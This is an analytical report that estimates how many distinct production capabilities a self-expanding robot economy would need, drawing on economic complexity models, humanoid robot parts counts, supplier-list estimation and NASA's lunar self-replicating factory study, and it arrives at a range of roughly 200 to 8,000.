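In 2019, Penny Mealy, Doyne Farmer and Alexander Teytelboym argued that the Economic Complexity Index (ECI), despite its name, gives similar scores to countries with similar exports and does not count the capabilities a country has. In Huang and Chen's summary of the argument (*Across Time and (Product) Space*, 2025), the ECI's equation is the same as one that computer scientists use to split a network into two balanced groups with few links between them.

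An earlier analysis by Eric Kemp-Benedict supports the same conclusion. Multiplying each country's diversity by its ECI and adding up the results always gives zero (in the example, 2 + 2 + 0 − 2 − 2). The ECI can still be correlated with diversity in real data, but it is not a refined count of products.

Hidalgo and Stojkoski (2025), in *The Theory of Economic Complexity*, accept that the ECI sorts countries into clusters and offer an explanation of what the clusters are. They simulated economies with known capability levels, calculated each economy's exports, and computed the ECI from those exports. With a single capability, the ECI separated economies with more than the average level from those with less. With ten capabilities, 100 economies and 1,000 products, it ranked the economies in exactly the right order.

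Diversity did worse on the same test. The economies with the most products had a capability level of about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the most capable economies concentrated on demanding products. Small, specialised economies such as Switzerland and Singapore fit this pattern, as they have a high ECI but fewer products than some less complex countries.

The ranking held up as long as countries that were strong in one capability tended to be strong in others. When Hidalgo and Stojkoski replaced part of each capability level with random numbers, the ECI still worked when 60 per cent was random but failed at around 65 per cent. They also simulated a world in which every economy had the same average level and specialised in its own set of related capabilities, so ranking economies by complexity made no sense.

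The critique and the reply are therefore compatible. The ECI sorts countries by similarity, which reflects capability levels only if capabilities tend to occur together. Hidalgo and Stojkoski also ran the test with 2, 5, 10, 15, 30 and 60 capabilities, and the ECI ranked the economies correctly every time, so the ranking cannot be used to infer how many capabilities there are.

### A model with a number in it

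To get a number, Hausmann and Hidalgo made stronger assumptions in their 2011 model. Each product requires a set of capabilities, and each country has a set of capabilities. For example, a shoe factory and a circuit-board factory both need accountants and cleaners, but only the shoe factory needs people who can tan leather. A country makes every product for which it has all the required capabilities, and no others.

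The model has three parameters:

- $N$, the number of capabilities in the world
- $r$, the probability that a country has any given capability
- $q$, the probability that a product requires any given capability

In the model, all capabilities are alike, and countries have them and products need them at random. Hausmann and Hidalgo do not identify any specific capability. They recognise that some capabilities can replace others, but they assume that such substitutes can be merged into groups until no group can replace another, so one capability in the model may be a whole family of skills.

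The average product needs $qN$ capabilities, and a country has all of them with probability $r$ multiplied by itself $qN$ times. That gives the *density* of the grid, the share of its cells that contain a 1:

$$\eta = r^{qN}$$

In HS data for 232 countries and 5,109 products, 8.54 per cent of the cells contain a 1. The best fit has $N = 70$, $r = 0.89$ and $q = 0.3016$, so in the model the average product needs 21.1 capabilities and the predicted share of 1s is $0.89^{21.1}$, or 8.5 per cent. Hausmann and Hidalgo chose $q$ to match the observed share, so this agreement is not evidence for the model.

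The formula is also an approximation, since it assumes that every product needs the average number of capabilities. If the number varies between products, the density is $[1 - q(1-r)]^N$, which is 9.4 per cent with the same values. Raising $q$ to 0.314 would bring the density back to 8.5 per cent, so the error is small.

### How the calibration reaches 65 to 80

Density alone cannot determine $N$. If $r$ stays at 0.89, 30 capabilities with $q = 0.70$ give about the same density as 700 capabilities with $q = 0.03$, because products need 21 capabilities on average in both cases. Hausmann and Hidalgo therefore used the density formula to set $q$ and two other patterns in the data to choose $N$ and $r$.

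They first fitted the model to the relationship between real countries' diversity and the average ubiquity of their products. The model predicts that average ubiquity falls as diversity rises. Many combinations of parameter values fit about equally well, roughly wherever $N$ was above 30 and $r$ was above 0.7.

This is because the curve changes little once $N$ is large. For a country that exports 8.5 per cent of all products, the model with 70 capabilities predicts that 11.5 per cent of countries export its average product. With 700 capabilities and $q$ a tenth as large, the prediction is 12.7 per cent.

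Hausmann and Hidalgo next looked at pairs of products. The *proximity* of two products is the number of countries that export both, divided by the number that export the more common one. If 20 countries export bearings, 10 export gears and 8 export both, the proximity is 8/20, or 0.4. They simulated the model with many values of $N$ and $r$ and compared the distribution of proximities with the real one. A band of values again fitted well, but it overlapped the earlier band in only a small region.

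They repeated the whole procedure on a shorter list of products, the Standard International Trade Classification (SITC), and with a looser RCA threshold of 0.5:

| Product list | RCA threshold | Density | $N$ | $r$ | $q$ | Capabilities per product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SITC, 772 products | 0.5 | 19.6% | 65 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 11 |
| SITC, 772 products | 1 | 13.5% | 80 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 14 |
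| HS, 5,109 products | 0.5 | 12.6% | 70 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 18 |
| HS, 5,109 products | 1 | 8.5% | 70 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 21 |

The range from 65 to 80 is the spread of these four best fits, not a margin of error, and the true uncertainty is probably wider. Reassuringly, a product list nearly seven times as long does not raise the estimated number of capabilities. However, the number of capabilities an average product needs nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom one, even though the factories behind the data are the same.

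Part of this comes from using RCA as a test of what a country can make. In the model, a country with all 70 capabilities makes all 5,109 products, but in the data, a country scores 0 for any product that makes up a smaller share of its exports than of world exports, even if it makes a lot of that product.

Hidalgo and Stojkoski object to this shortcut. The 2011 model produces the grid of ones and zeros directly, while theirs first produces output and then calculates RCA from it, as researchers do with real trade data. In the 2011 model, a country with more capabilities always has more products, but in theirs, diversity can fall among the most capable countries. The calibration may therefore treat some very capable countries as if they lacked capabilities.

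### What one missing capability costs

If a country lacks $m$ capabilities, it can make a product only if the product needs none of them. Each missing capability is irrelevant to a product with probability $1-q$, so the country can make a share $(1-q)^m$ of all products. The table uses the HS values:

| Capabilities missing, out of 70 | Share of products the country can make | Products, out of 5,109 |
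|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5,109 |
| 1 | 70% | 3,568 |
| 2 | 49% | 2,492 |
| 5 | 17% | 849 |
| 10 | 3% | 141 |
| 20 | 0.08% | 4 |

Hausmann and Hidalgo's own approximation gives slightly higher shares, about 74 per cent with one capability missing and 5 per cent with ten.

A country gains far more from a new capability if it already has most of the others. Going from ten missing capabilities to nine adds about 60 products, while acquiring the last one adds about 1,540. Hausmann and Hidalgo call the resulting stagnation the *quiescence trap*, in which a poor country has little reason to acquire a capability because it lacks the others needed to use it. The range of products a robot economy could make would likewise grow slowly at first, then very fast as it acquired the last few capabilities.

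These figures depend on all capabilities being equally widely used. With $q = 0.30$, losing any one of them, even leather tanning, would stop production of 30 per cent of the world's products. Most real capabilities are needed for fewer products. If the average product still needed 21 capabilities but each capability was used in only 3 per cent of products, there would have to be 700 capabilities.

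The model also implies that poor countries have surprisingly many capabilities. A country that exports only 1 per cent of products competitively would have about 57 of the 70. That is hard to accept if a capability means something like precision grinding, but it makes more sense if most of the 70 are things that nearly every country has to some degree, such as ports or a basic legal system.

The model assigns capabilities to products at random, so it cannot be used to identify the ones that matter for robots. Ten products chosen at random would together need about 68 of the 70 capabilities on average. The result would therefore be almost the same for an economy that made robots and their machinery as for one that made shirts, cheese and furniture.

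### Sixteen features in similar data

Utkovski, Pradier and colleagues (2017), in *Economic Complexity Unfolded*, also inferred hidden capabilities from trade, finding 16 in 2010 SITC data for 126 countries and 744 products. Like Hausmann and Hidalgo, they assumed that unseen factors connect countries to products, but they let the factors differ from one another and did not fix their number in advance.

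Utkovski and colleagues used a statistical method called the *Indian buffet process*, which treats countries as customers at a buffet with endless dishes and capabilities as the dishes. The $n$th customer takes each dish that earlier customers have tried with probability $m/n$, where $m$ is the number of earlier customers who took it. The customer then tries a few new dishes, with later customers trying fewer on average. In the standard version, $\alpha$ is the average number of dishes the first customer takes, and before the model is fitted to trade data, 126 customers would try about $5.4\alpha$ different dishes in total on average. Utkovski and colleagues modified the process so that some countries could take many more dishes than others. The trade data then determine which dishes the model keeps.

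The result is a list of 16 *features*, each with the products it most favours. One of them applies to every country, so 15 distinguish countries from one another. Several matter to robot makers:

| Feature's main products | Countries with it, on average |
|---|---|
| Clothing | 46 |
| Electric motor and generator parts, valves, control instruments | 32 |
| Vehicles and vehicle parts | 31 |
| Measuring and electrical instruments | 22 |
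| Computers, calculators, audio and video equipment | 17 |
| Machine-tool parts, tool holders, grinding stones | 15 |
| Synthetic rubber, silicones and other polymers | 11 |

These groups are much easier to interpret than 70 anonymous capabilities. Utkovski and colleagues report that the groups changed little when they used data from another year or the HS product classification. Among products that countries did not yet export competitively, between 32 and 44 per cent of those the model rated most likely became competitive exports within four years, compared with 7 per cent of products chosen at random.

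However, some results look wrong. Among the countries with the polymer feature, North Korea has the fewest other features, which probably reflects faulty trade records. Another feature combines baked goods, metal containers, paper articles and detergents, which share no obvious skill.

The gap between 16 and 70 arises mostly because the features found by Utkovski and colleagues differ from the capabilities in the 2011 model. Their model adds up the weights of a country's features, so a single feature can be enough to make a product likely. In the 2011 model, a country needs every capability a product requires. A clothing factory needs cutting, sewing, reliable electricity and a way to ship its goods. These would be several capabilities in the 2011 model, but they can become a single clothing feature if the same countries tend to have all of them.

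The models also differ in how many capabilities countries have. In the 2011 model, a country that exports 1 per cent of products has four-fifths of the capabilities. When Utkovski and colleagues extended their model to several decades, about 16 per cent of countries in an average year had only the feature that all countries share. Both models can fit the same exports because neither study observed capabilities directly.

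### Related capabilities

Huang and Chen think the main weakness of the 2011 model is that its capabilities are identical and unrelated. Looms and dyeing go together because many products need both, but the model is just as likely to combine looms with vaccine research. Huang and Chen therefore sort capabilities into groups. Each product starts with one capability and gains others, which are more likely to come from the same group.

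They fitted their model to HS data for 5,008 products in four separate years. It reproduces much of the network that links products by proximity, including how strongly products are connected and how they cluster. It works less well for individual countries. For exports in 2005, it explained on average 17 per cent of the uncertainty in how a country's exports are spread between simple and complex products.

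They also estimated which capabilities each country had and found that the average complexity of these capabilities predicted growth over the next 20 years slightly better than the ECI. The model with capabilities explained 15 per cent of the differences in growth, compared with 11 per cent for the model with the ECI. However, the model with capabilities also included population, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the capabilities.

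In the fitted model, capabilities used in simple products combined across groups about nine times as readily as those used in complex products. If this were true of real skills, an economy could reuse its basic skills widely but would have to learn advanced ones separately. Huang and Chen are cautious about that conclusion and say the model's capabilities are not meant to match real ones exactly.

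The group sizes are set in the model, so Huang and Chen do not provide an independent count of the world's capabilities. Hidalgo and Stojkoski do not provide one either, because they chose the number of capabilities in each simulation. Their work makes it more plausible that export data contain information about capabilities, but it does not make 70 a better estimate.

### The inputs that countries import

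All of these methods assume that countries lack some things they cannot easily buy abroad. Hidalgo and Hausmann's 2009 paper gives property rights, regulation, infrastructure and specific labour skills as examples. The model in the 2011 paper leaves out inputs that a country can easily import, on the explicit assumption that they do not determine where production takes place.

That is reasonable for explaining trade. A country that imports the chip, magnets and bearings for a robot joint and assembles them well can export robot joints. The joint then appears in the data as that country's export, and the model infers the capabilities that assembly required of local workers, firms and institutions. Chip-making is not among them, because the country can export the joint without knowing how to make a chip.

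An economy that had to make everything itself would also need to know how to make chips, silicon wafers, magnet alloys and the machines that produce them. In such an economy, an average product would need far more than the 21 capabilities in the HS calibration.

The total of 70 is less affected, because some country exports chips, so the total can include the capabilities behind them. Specialised equipment is harder to detect. If every country that exports chips buys its lithography machines from the same Dutch company, the skill of building those machines is almost impossible to infer from chip exports. The machines are also hard to distinguish in trade data, because they share an HS heading with other chip-making equipment.

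The number of capabilities a country needs to export a product can fall without any production step becoming easier. Hausmann and Hidalgo describe how a country that wanted to make shirts once had to master design, choosing and buying cloth, cutting, sewing, branding and distribution. Now many countries enter the business by cutting and sewing to order, while firms elsewhere do the rest. Each country needs fewer capabilities, but making and selling a shirt still takes all of them. An economy of robots with no trading partners would have to supply them all itself.

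## Estimating the capabilities a self-expanding robot economy would need

The counts in the earlier sections run from 16 to about 60,000:

| Count | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 16 | hidden features that explain which countries export which products |
| 65 to 80 | capabilities in a model of world exports, which leaves out inputs that countries can easily import |
| 398 | industries in the American input-output table that Binder used |
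| 5,612 | six-digit headings in the Harmonized System |
| 13,000 | firms in Toyota's supplier database in 2015 |
| about 30,000 | parts in a car |
| about 60,000 | Toyota's suppliers in Japan, with a firm counted again for each chain it belongs to |

Most of the spread comes from the choice of unit, as gear cutting shows. The American table puts gear makers in the same industry as makers of speed changers and drives, and the HS puts gears under the same heading as gearboxes and ball screws. A count of parts includes each of the dozens of gears in a car, and a count of suppliers includes every firm that cuts gears for Toyota. The export models do not show gear cutting at all, because they can separate two skills only if some countries have one without the other, and countries that cut gears well usually machine other precise parts well too.

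The counts also differ in scope. The export models cover clothing and cheese as well as machinery, while Toyota's figures cover one company's cars and leave out the machines that make them. None of the counts starts from a robot, but an estimate that does could use the same data in five steps:

1. Decide what the economy will make, import and stockpile.
2. List the parts of a robot and group them into kinds of product.
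3. Add the inputs to those products, and the machines that make them, until nothing new appears.
4. Merge products that come from the same process.
5. Allow for what the lists miss.

### Deciding what to make inside

The number of processes needed to build a robot depends heavily on where one draws the boundary. *Arcadian* (2026) describes an open-source humanoid robot that a laboratory can build for about $6,800. The builder has some metal parts cut with a waterjet, prints other parts in plastic on a desktop machine, and buys the rest. Including assembly, that is three processes. Making the motors and chips takes far more, but suppliers outside the boundary do that work.

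*Securing the Robotics Supply Chain* (2026) reports that robots assembled in the United States rely on foreign sensors, wiring and especially motors, and that even parts designed there usually have to be made abroad. Counting only the work done in American robot factories would therefore miss most of the work needed to build a robot.

A stockpile can replace a capability for a while, but growth uses it up quickly. Suppose an economy doubles every year and starts with ten years' supply of some part at its first-year rate of use. It uses one year's supply in the first year, two in the second and four in the third, so the stock runs out partway through the fourth. Imports would have to grow with the economy. After ten doublings, it would need about a thousand times as many imported chips as at the start. An item belongs outside the boundary only if the outside supply can grow as fast as the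 economy, or if the economy needs so little of it that a stockpile would last.

The boundary should also include a group of factories, not just a single robot. Forethought expects many of the first machines to be humanoid, because most existing equipment suits human workers, but thinks specialised machines would later be more efficient. A humanoid's parts list is therefore a convenient starting point, but most of the capabilities will come from the factories that produce the robot.

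### Counting the parts of a humanoid

Tesla has given one of the few published part counts. According to Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026), Elon Musk told investors in the spring that Tesla's Optimus humanoid had over 10,000 unique parts, none of which had been through mass production, and that the part furthest behind would set the pace of production. Musk was explaining why output would start slowly, so he had reason to stress the difficulty. The Next Web's *Musk says Optimus will be the hardest product Tesla has ever scaled* also gives roughly 10,000 and adds that Tesla is building its manufacturing base from scratch, while Chinese competitors can buy motors from smartphone makers' suppliers.

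A count of unique parts leaves out repeats but treats each size of screw as a separate part. It probably also counts a bought-in chip as one part, however many steps it took to make. Such choices can change the total a lot. Toyota says a car has about 30,000 parts, while *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to a 1980 NASA study, gives 3,000 to 4,500. Cars have become more complicated since 1980, but some of the gap probably comes from whether an assembly such as a radio is counted as one part or hundreds.

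Other sources list costs instead of counting parts. Shin (2026) reports that the Chinese firm Zhongyou Securities estimated the components of Unitree's G1 humanoid at 41,574 yuan, about half the retail price. Anyone can buy many of these, including the cameras, laser scanner and main chip. This makes the robot easier for Unitree to build, but an economy without outside suppliers would have to make these components itself. *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (2025) publishes itemised lists for a smaller robot with a 3D-printed structure. The printed parts in one type of joint drive cost at most $4, which suggests that the parts a small laboratory can make itself are among the cheapest.

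An analyst would next group the 10,000 parts into kinds of product, such as ball bearings, screws, motors and circuit boards. This might leave several hundred kinds, although nobody has published such a grouping for Optimus.

### Adding inputs and machines

The next step is to list everything upstream, using a product network such as AIPNET or the one by O'Clery and colleagues as a first draft. An analyst would have to check the links and add missing ones, especially for machines, buildings and tools that factories make for themselves.

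NASA's 1980 study of a factory that would copy itself on the Moon, *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), sets out the condition for the list to stop growing. If making each part requires, on average, fewer than one new part that is not yet on the list, the list ends at a finite length. If that average is a constant $m$, a list that starts with $N_0$ items ends with

$$N = \frac{N_0}{1-m}$$

Starting with 500 kinds of product gives a final list of 1,000 if $m$ is 0.5 and 5,000 if $m$ is 0.9. In practice $m$ falls as the list grows, because more of the inputs are already on it. Loops bring in most of heavy industry wherever the tracing starts, so doubling the number of parts in the robot would probably change the final list very little.

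The NASA team also drew up questions for finding gaps. They asked whether the factory could assemble all its machines, make their parts, extract the materials and mine the minerals. They also asked whether it could transport, check, store and repair everything, control it with its own computers and supply its own power. For each activity, they asked whether the factory could do it at all, do enough of it and do it fast enough. A bill of materials covers only a few of these questions, and doesn't show, for example, how a factory checks that a bearing is round.

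If the list's entries are HS headings, it can be no longer than the HS. Dropping food, textiles and clothing would leave roughly 4,000 headings. Some of these are consumer goods and many are alternative materials, so robots might need only half that number, but this is a guess until someone traces the links and checks them.

### Merging by process and by occupation

Products made by the same process should count as one capability. Engineers' lists of manufacturing processes can help with this, but they differ in detail. The German standard DIN 8580 has six main groups: shaping material that has no fixed form (casting, for example), forming, cutting, joining, coating, and changing a material's properties. Six is too few, since the cutting group includes both scissors and lasers. The NASA team estimated in 1980 that industry used perhaps 300 fundamentally distinct fabrication techniques. That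 level of detail is more useful, but the estimate is dated and leaves out much of the chemical processing that turns ore and oil into materials.

Even a list of 300 techniques would miss some important differences. Grinding is one technique, but a shop that grinds garden tools cannot grind the gears for a robot joint. An analyst would have to decide when a difference in precision amounts to a different capability. A practical test is whether a competent factory could switch from one product to the other in a few weeks with the equipment it already has. Stamping a new shape would pass, because it needs only a new die. Moving an advanced chip to another production line would fail, as Renesas found.

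Products can also be grouped by the occupations involved in making them, because workers hold much of the know-how. The US Department of Labor's O*NET database describes the tasks, skills and tools of more than 900 occupations. In *From Products to Capabilities*, Schetter, Diodato and colleagues (2024) used a related source, a US survey of who works in which industry, to measure capabilities directly instead of inferring them from exports. They call the result a "genotypic" product space because it compares products by the know-how that goes into them, as a biologist might compare animals by their genes instead of their appearance.

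They recorded which of 444 occupations each of 88 goods-producing industries employed in 2002. They then measured how much of industry $p$'s workforce industry $p'$ could already supply:

$$\Gamma_{pp'} = \frac{\sum_a P_{pa}P_{p'a}}{\sum_a P_{pa}}$$

Here $P_{pa}$ is 1 if industry $p$ employs occupation $a$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose bearing makers employ 120 occupations, gear makers employ 150, and they have 110 in common. A country that makes gears needs 10 new occupations to make bearings, and $\Gamma$ is 110/120, or 0.92. A country that makes bearings needs 40 new occupations to make gears, and $\Gamma$ is 110/150, or 0.73. Measures based on exports usually treat the two moves as equally hard.

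The average industry used 126 occupations. Leather tanning used the fewest (39), and navigational and medical instrument manufacturing used the most (204). Industries that used many occupations also tended to use more specialised ones, which is discouraging for a self-expanding robot economy because robots depend on instruments and precise machinery.

Schetter and colleagues then inferred each country's skills by assuming that a country had people with the skills for an occupation if it competitively exported any product that used that occupation. The average country competitively exported the products of about 21 of the 88 industries, and these 21 used 302 of the 444 occupations. The Netherlands had the most occupations, 397. Angola competitively exported only oil and gas, which used 138.

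Since 21 industries involve 302 occupations, an economy seems to need most industrial occupations to run a modest range of industries, and each further industry would add only a few. A robot economy that left out clothing and food would probably still need 300 to 400 occupations.

However, that figure includes accounting clerks, whom all 88 industries employ. They produce no goods, and a robot economy could leave their work to software. The figure also counts machinists as one occupation, whether they make brackets or turbine blades. It relies on the assumption that factories everywhere employ the same occupations as American ones did in 2002, which is doubtful for poor countries with little automation. A count of occupations also leaves out equipment, so it doesn't distinguish a country that has both skilled machinists and the grinding machines they need from one that has only the machinists.

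### Estimating what the lists miss

Any list built this way will be incomplete, but comparing two lists can give a rough idea of how much is missing. The earlier estimate of about 13,500 supply links among chip firms used this method, which comes from ecology.

As an invented example, suppose one team lists a robot maker's upstream suppliers from customs records and finds 400. Another team works from interviews and finds 300, of which 60 are also on the first team's list. The first team has therefore found 60 of the second team's 300 suppliers, or a fifth. If it found a fifth of all the suppliers as well, the total is five times 400:

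$$N = \frac{400 \times 300}{60} = 2{,}000$$

The two lists together contain 640 names, so about 1,360 suppliers are on neither. Because only 60 names appear on both lists, chance alone could move the estimate by about 400 in either direction.

Even so, the estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that being on one list makes a supplier no more likely to be on the other. Real lists tend to include the same large, well-known firms. Suppose there are 200 prominent suppliers and each team finds 100 of them, with 50 in common. The first team's other 300 names and the second team's other 200 then come from the obscure suppliers, and 10 of these are on both lists. Applying the same formula to the obscure suppliers alone gives 300 × 200 / 10, or 6,000. The true total would be 6,200, although the lists have the same lengths and overlap as before.

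Some suppliers may have no chance of appearing on either list, which makes the estimate too low. If neither team asks who makes the factories' machines, comparing the lists cannot show how many machine makers are missing. Failing to match different names for the same firm makes the estimate too high. If 20 more firms appear on both lists under different names, the real overlap is 80 and the estimate falls to 1,500. These errors are easier to correct than omissions shared by both lists, since someone can check the names.

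For the robot estimate, the lists should contain capabilities rather than suppliers, since a thousand missing suppliers might all do work already listed. Two teams could independently list the processes behind the same robot, one using teardowns and factory visits and the other using transaction records. Two lists from the same language model would overlap heavily, so the estimated total would be too low.

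### What the lunar factory could make

Engineers designing factories for the Moon have had to consider closure in more detail than economists have, because any part a factory could not make would have to come from Earth. A NASA team proposed a 100-tonne "seed" factory that would mine lunar soil and make another 100 tonnes of its own components each year. Under their definition of parts closure, a factory fully reproduces itself only if it can make every part of every machine in it.

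Earlier studies of space factories that were not designed to copy themselves had found that 90 to 96 per cent closure was possible. The remaining 4 to 10 per cent, which engineers call "vitamin parts", might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. These are light and hard to make, and every robot needs them. At that level of closure, a 100-tonne factory would need 4 to 10 tonnes of parts from Earth for each copy.

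The team went further with materials. For each chemical element $n$, they calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil the factory would have to process for each kilogram of output:

$$R_n = \frac{O_n}{E_n I_n}$$

$O_n$ is the share of the element in the output, $I_n$ is its share in lunar soil, and $E_n$ is the share the factory recovers, which the team set at 93 per cent. The soil is 13.2 per cent iron, so a factory that was half iron would need about 4 kg of soil per kilogram of itself. Copper makes up only 14 parts per million of the soil, so even a factory that was 1 per cent copper would need about 750 kg of soil per kilogram.

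The element that is hardest to collect sets the total, so the team compared three lists of elements:

| List of elements | Number of elements | Soil per kg of output for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| Everything American industry used in the 1970s | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| Average human use of non-renewable materials, without fuel | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| The lunar factory's own design | 18 | 45 kg |

With any of the three lists, 2 to 14 kg of soil was enough for 90 per cent closure by weight, and nearly all the difficulty was in the last 10 per cent. The lunar design did well because the team avoided scarce elements, for example by making wire from aluminium and insulating it with threads of melted rock. The team concluded that 18 elements, 12 minerals and 11 other chemicals would be enough for the factory to make all its own materials, including those for its chips.

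The case for parts was much weaker. The team assumed that the seed had about a million parts of perhaps a thousand kinds, and judged that plaster casting, vapour deposition, extrusion and laser machining were probably enough to make them. They had no parts list, and estimated that a complete breakdown would take tens of thousands of working hours even for a simple system, so they argued only that parts closure was plausible. They also wrote that the smallest size of a self-sufficient "machine economy" was unknown.

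The study also cites an argument by Georg von Tiesenhausen and Wesley Darbro that closure must be possible. They reason that all existing machines are built from a finite number of kinds of part, that a finite number of operations makes those parts, and that an even smaller number of machines carries out those operations. This shows that a finite set of machines is enough, but not whether that set contains a hundred machines or a hundred thousand.

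The design is weakest on electronics. The study lists the mass of the electronics section as 3 tonnes in one place and 7 tonnes in another. A single machine that prints the finest patterns on modern chips weighs more than the whole 100-tonne seed. The lunar factory needed only chips that are simple by today's standards. A robot economy might manage with such chips too, but they could not run modern AI systems.

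### Later proposals and self-copying printers

Later plans still start from a seed but mostly postpone full closure. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* (2024) proposes landing a 10-tonne seed that would grow to 100 tonnes before copying itself. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) estimates the mass and time needed before lunar industry could sustain its own growth, and argues that most of the technical progress still needed is in robotics and 3D printing. Alex Ellery of Carleton University is developing a machine meant to make most of its own parts, including the metal ones. According to Space Settlement Progress' *Self-replicating “living” machines for lunar settlement*, Earth might at first supply the machine's electronics, motors and sensors.

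*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a volunteer project to update the NASA design. The project's lead engineer aims first for a factory that can make 99 per cent of itself by weight, and would then work on the last 1 per cent. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a paper from Carleton, explains that this last part matters so much because a self-copying factory has to make all its components and all the tools that make them. As with the robot joint, the missing 1 per cent could include every chip.

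People have built printers that make some of their own parts, but these fall far short of full closure. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, started the RepRap project in 2005 to design cheap 3D printers that print parts for more printers. An early model could print roughly half its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. Owners had to buy the motors, electronics, steel rods, hot nozzle and plastic, and assemble the machine by hand.

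RepRap can print 50 per cent of its own parts, but it uses only one process, melting plastic and laying it down in layers. Winding motors, drawing rods, refining copper, making chips and making the plastic are all separate processes, so the share of parts overstates how close RepRap is to copying itself. RepRap's designers also chose a shape that uses as many printed parts as possible, so the 50 per cent figure is a poor guide to how much of an ordinary machine a printer could make.

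### From 200 to 8,000

The steps can be combined into a rough calculation. It assumes that the economy makes almost everything inside, and its low and high cases use figures from the steps above:

| Step | Low case | High case | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of product, including machines | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2 times |
| Products per capability | 10 | 1.5 | about 7 times |
| Allowance for missed items | none | 3 times | 3 times |
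| **Capabilities** | **200** | **8,000** | **40 times** |

The low case assumes that ten products share each capability. This is roughly the ratio of 4,000 product headings to NASA's 300 techniques, with some room for the chemical processes that the 300 leave out. The high case uses the ratio from the robot joint at the start of the report, where 13 processes made 19 inputs. That ratio is low because the list is so short. Many more products would share each process in a list of thousands, so the high case is probably too high on this step. The threefold allowance comes from the invented supplier lists, where 640 known names implied a total of about 2,000. Real lists of processes might be more or less complete.

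Taking the middle value at each step gives about 1,300 capabilities. That figure isn't precise, but if a capability means being able to carry out one kind of production step, it is hard to see how a robot economy could manage with 16, or even 80. The 300 to 400 occupations also fall inside the range, but they are only a loose check, because merging by occupation is a choice about how finely to divide the work.

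With the boundary fixed, the estimate depends most on how products are merged. Improving it should therefore start with asking engineers which of perhaps 200 products from the upstream list one factory could make with the same equipment. Longer parts lists would help much less. Moving the boundary could change the estimate even more than merging, as Arcadian's three processes show, but it would also change the question, because the economy would then rely on someone else's capabilities.

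Even a perfect count of the capabilities industry now uses would be higher than the minimum an economy needs, because industry often uses several methods where one would do. Suppose half of 1,300 capabilities fell into groups of three interchangeable ones. An economy would need the other 650 and one from each group, or about 870 in all. Dropping one input can also remove the need for much of its supply chain. A robot maker that switched to motors without rare-earth magnets would no longer need to mine, separate, alloy or sinter rare earths, unless another product required them.

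Besides choosing among existing methods, designers can redesign the system to need fewer elements and techniques. The NASA team cut 84 elements to 18 and 300 techniques to four, though only on paper. *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems* calls the NASA design very complex and predicts that machines that build things molecule by molecule could be much simpler. It also points out that there isn't a single detailed design for a machine that physically copies itself, so nobody knows how much such a redesign would reduce what the system needs.

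The full count is an upper bound on the capabilities needed only if the list is complete. An economy built from a list of 500 capabilities that omits bearing makers, for example, would stop once its bearings wore out.

An economy could add some of the capabilities on the list later. The NASA team expected their factory to add equipment for recovering platinum and similar metals only after it reached full size. Forethought suggests that simple machines might copy themselves first and begin building complex ones later. The starting list could then be much shorter, but the simple machines would have to build the equipment for the next stage, and someone would have to work out the order of the stages.
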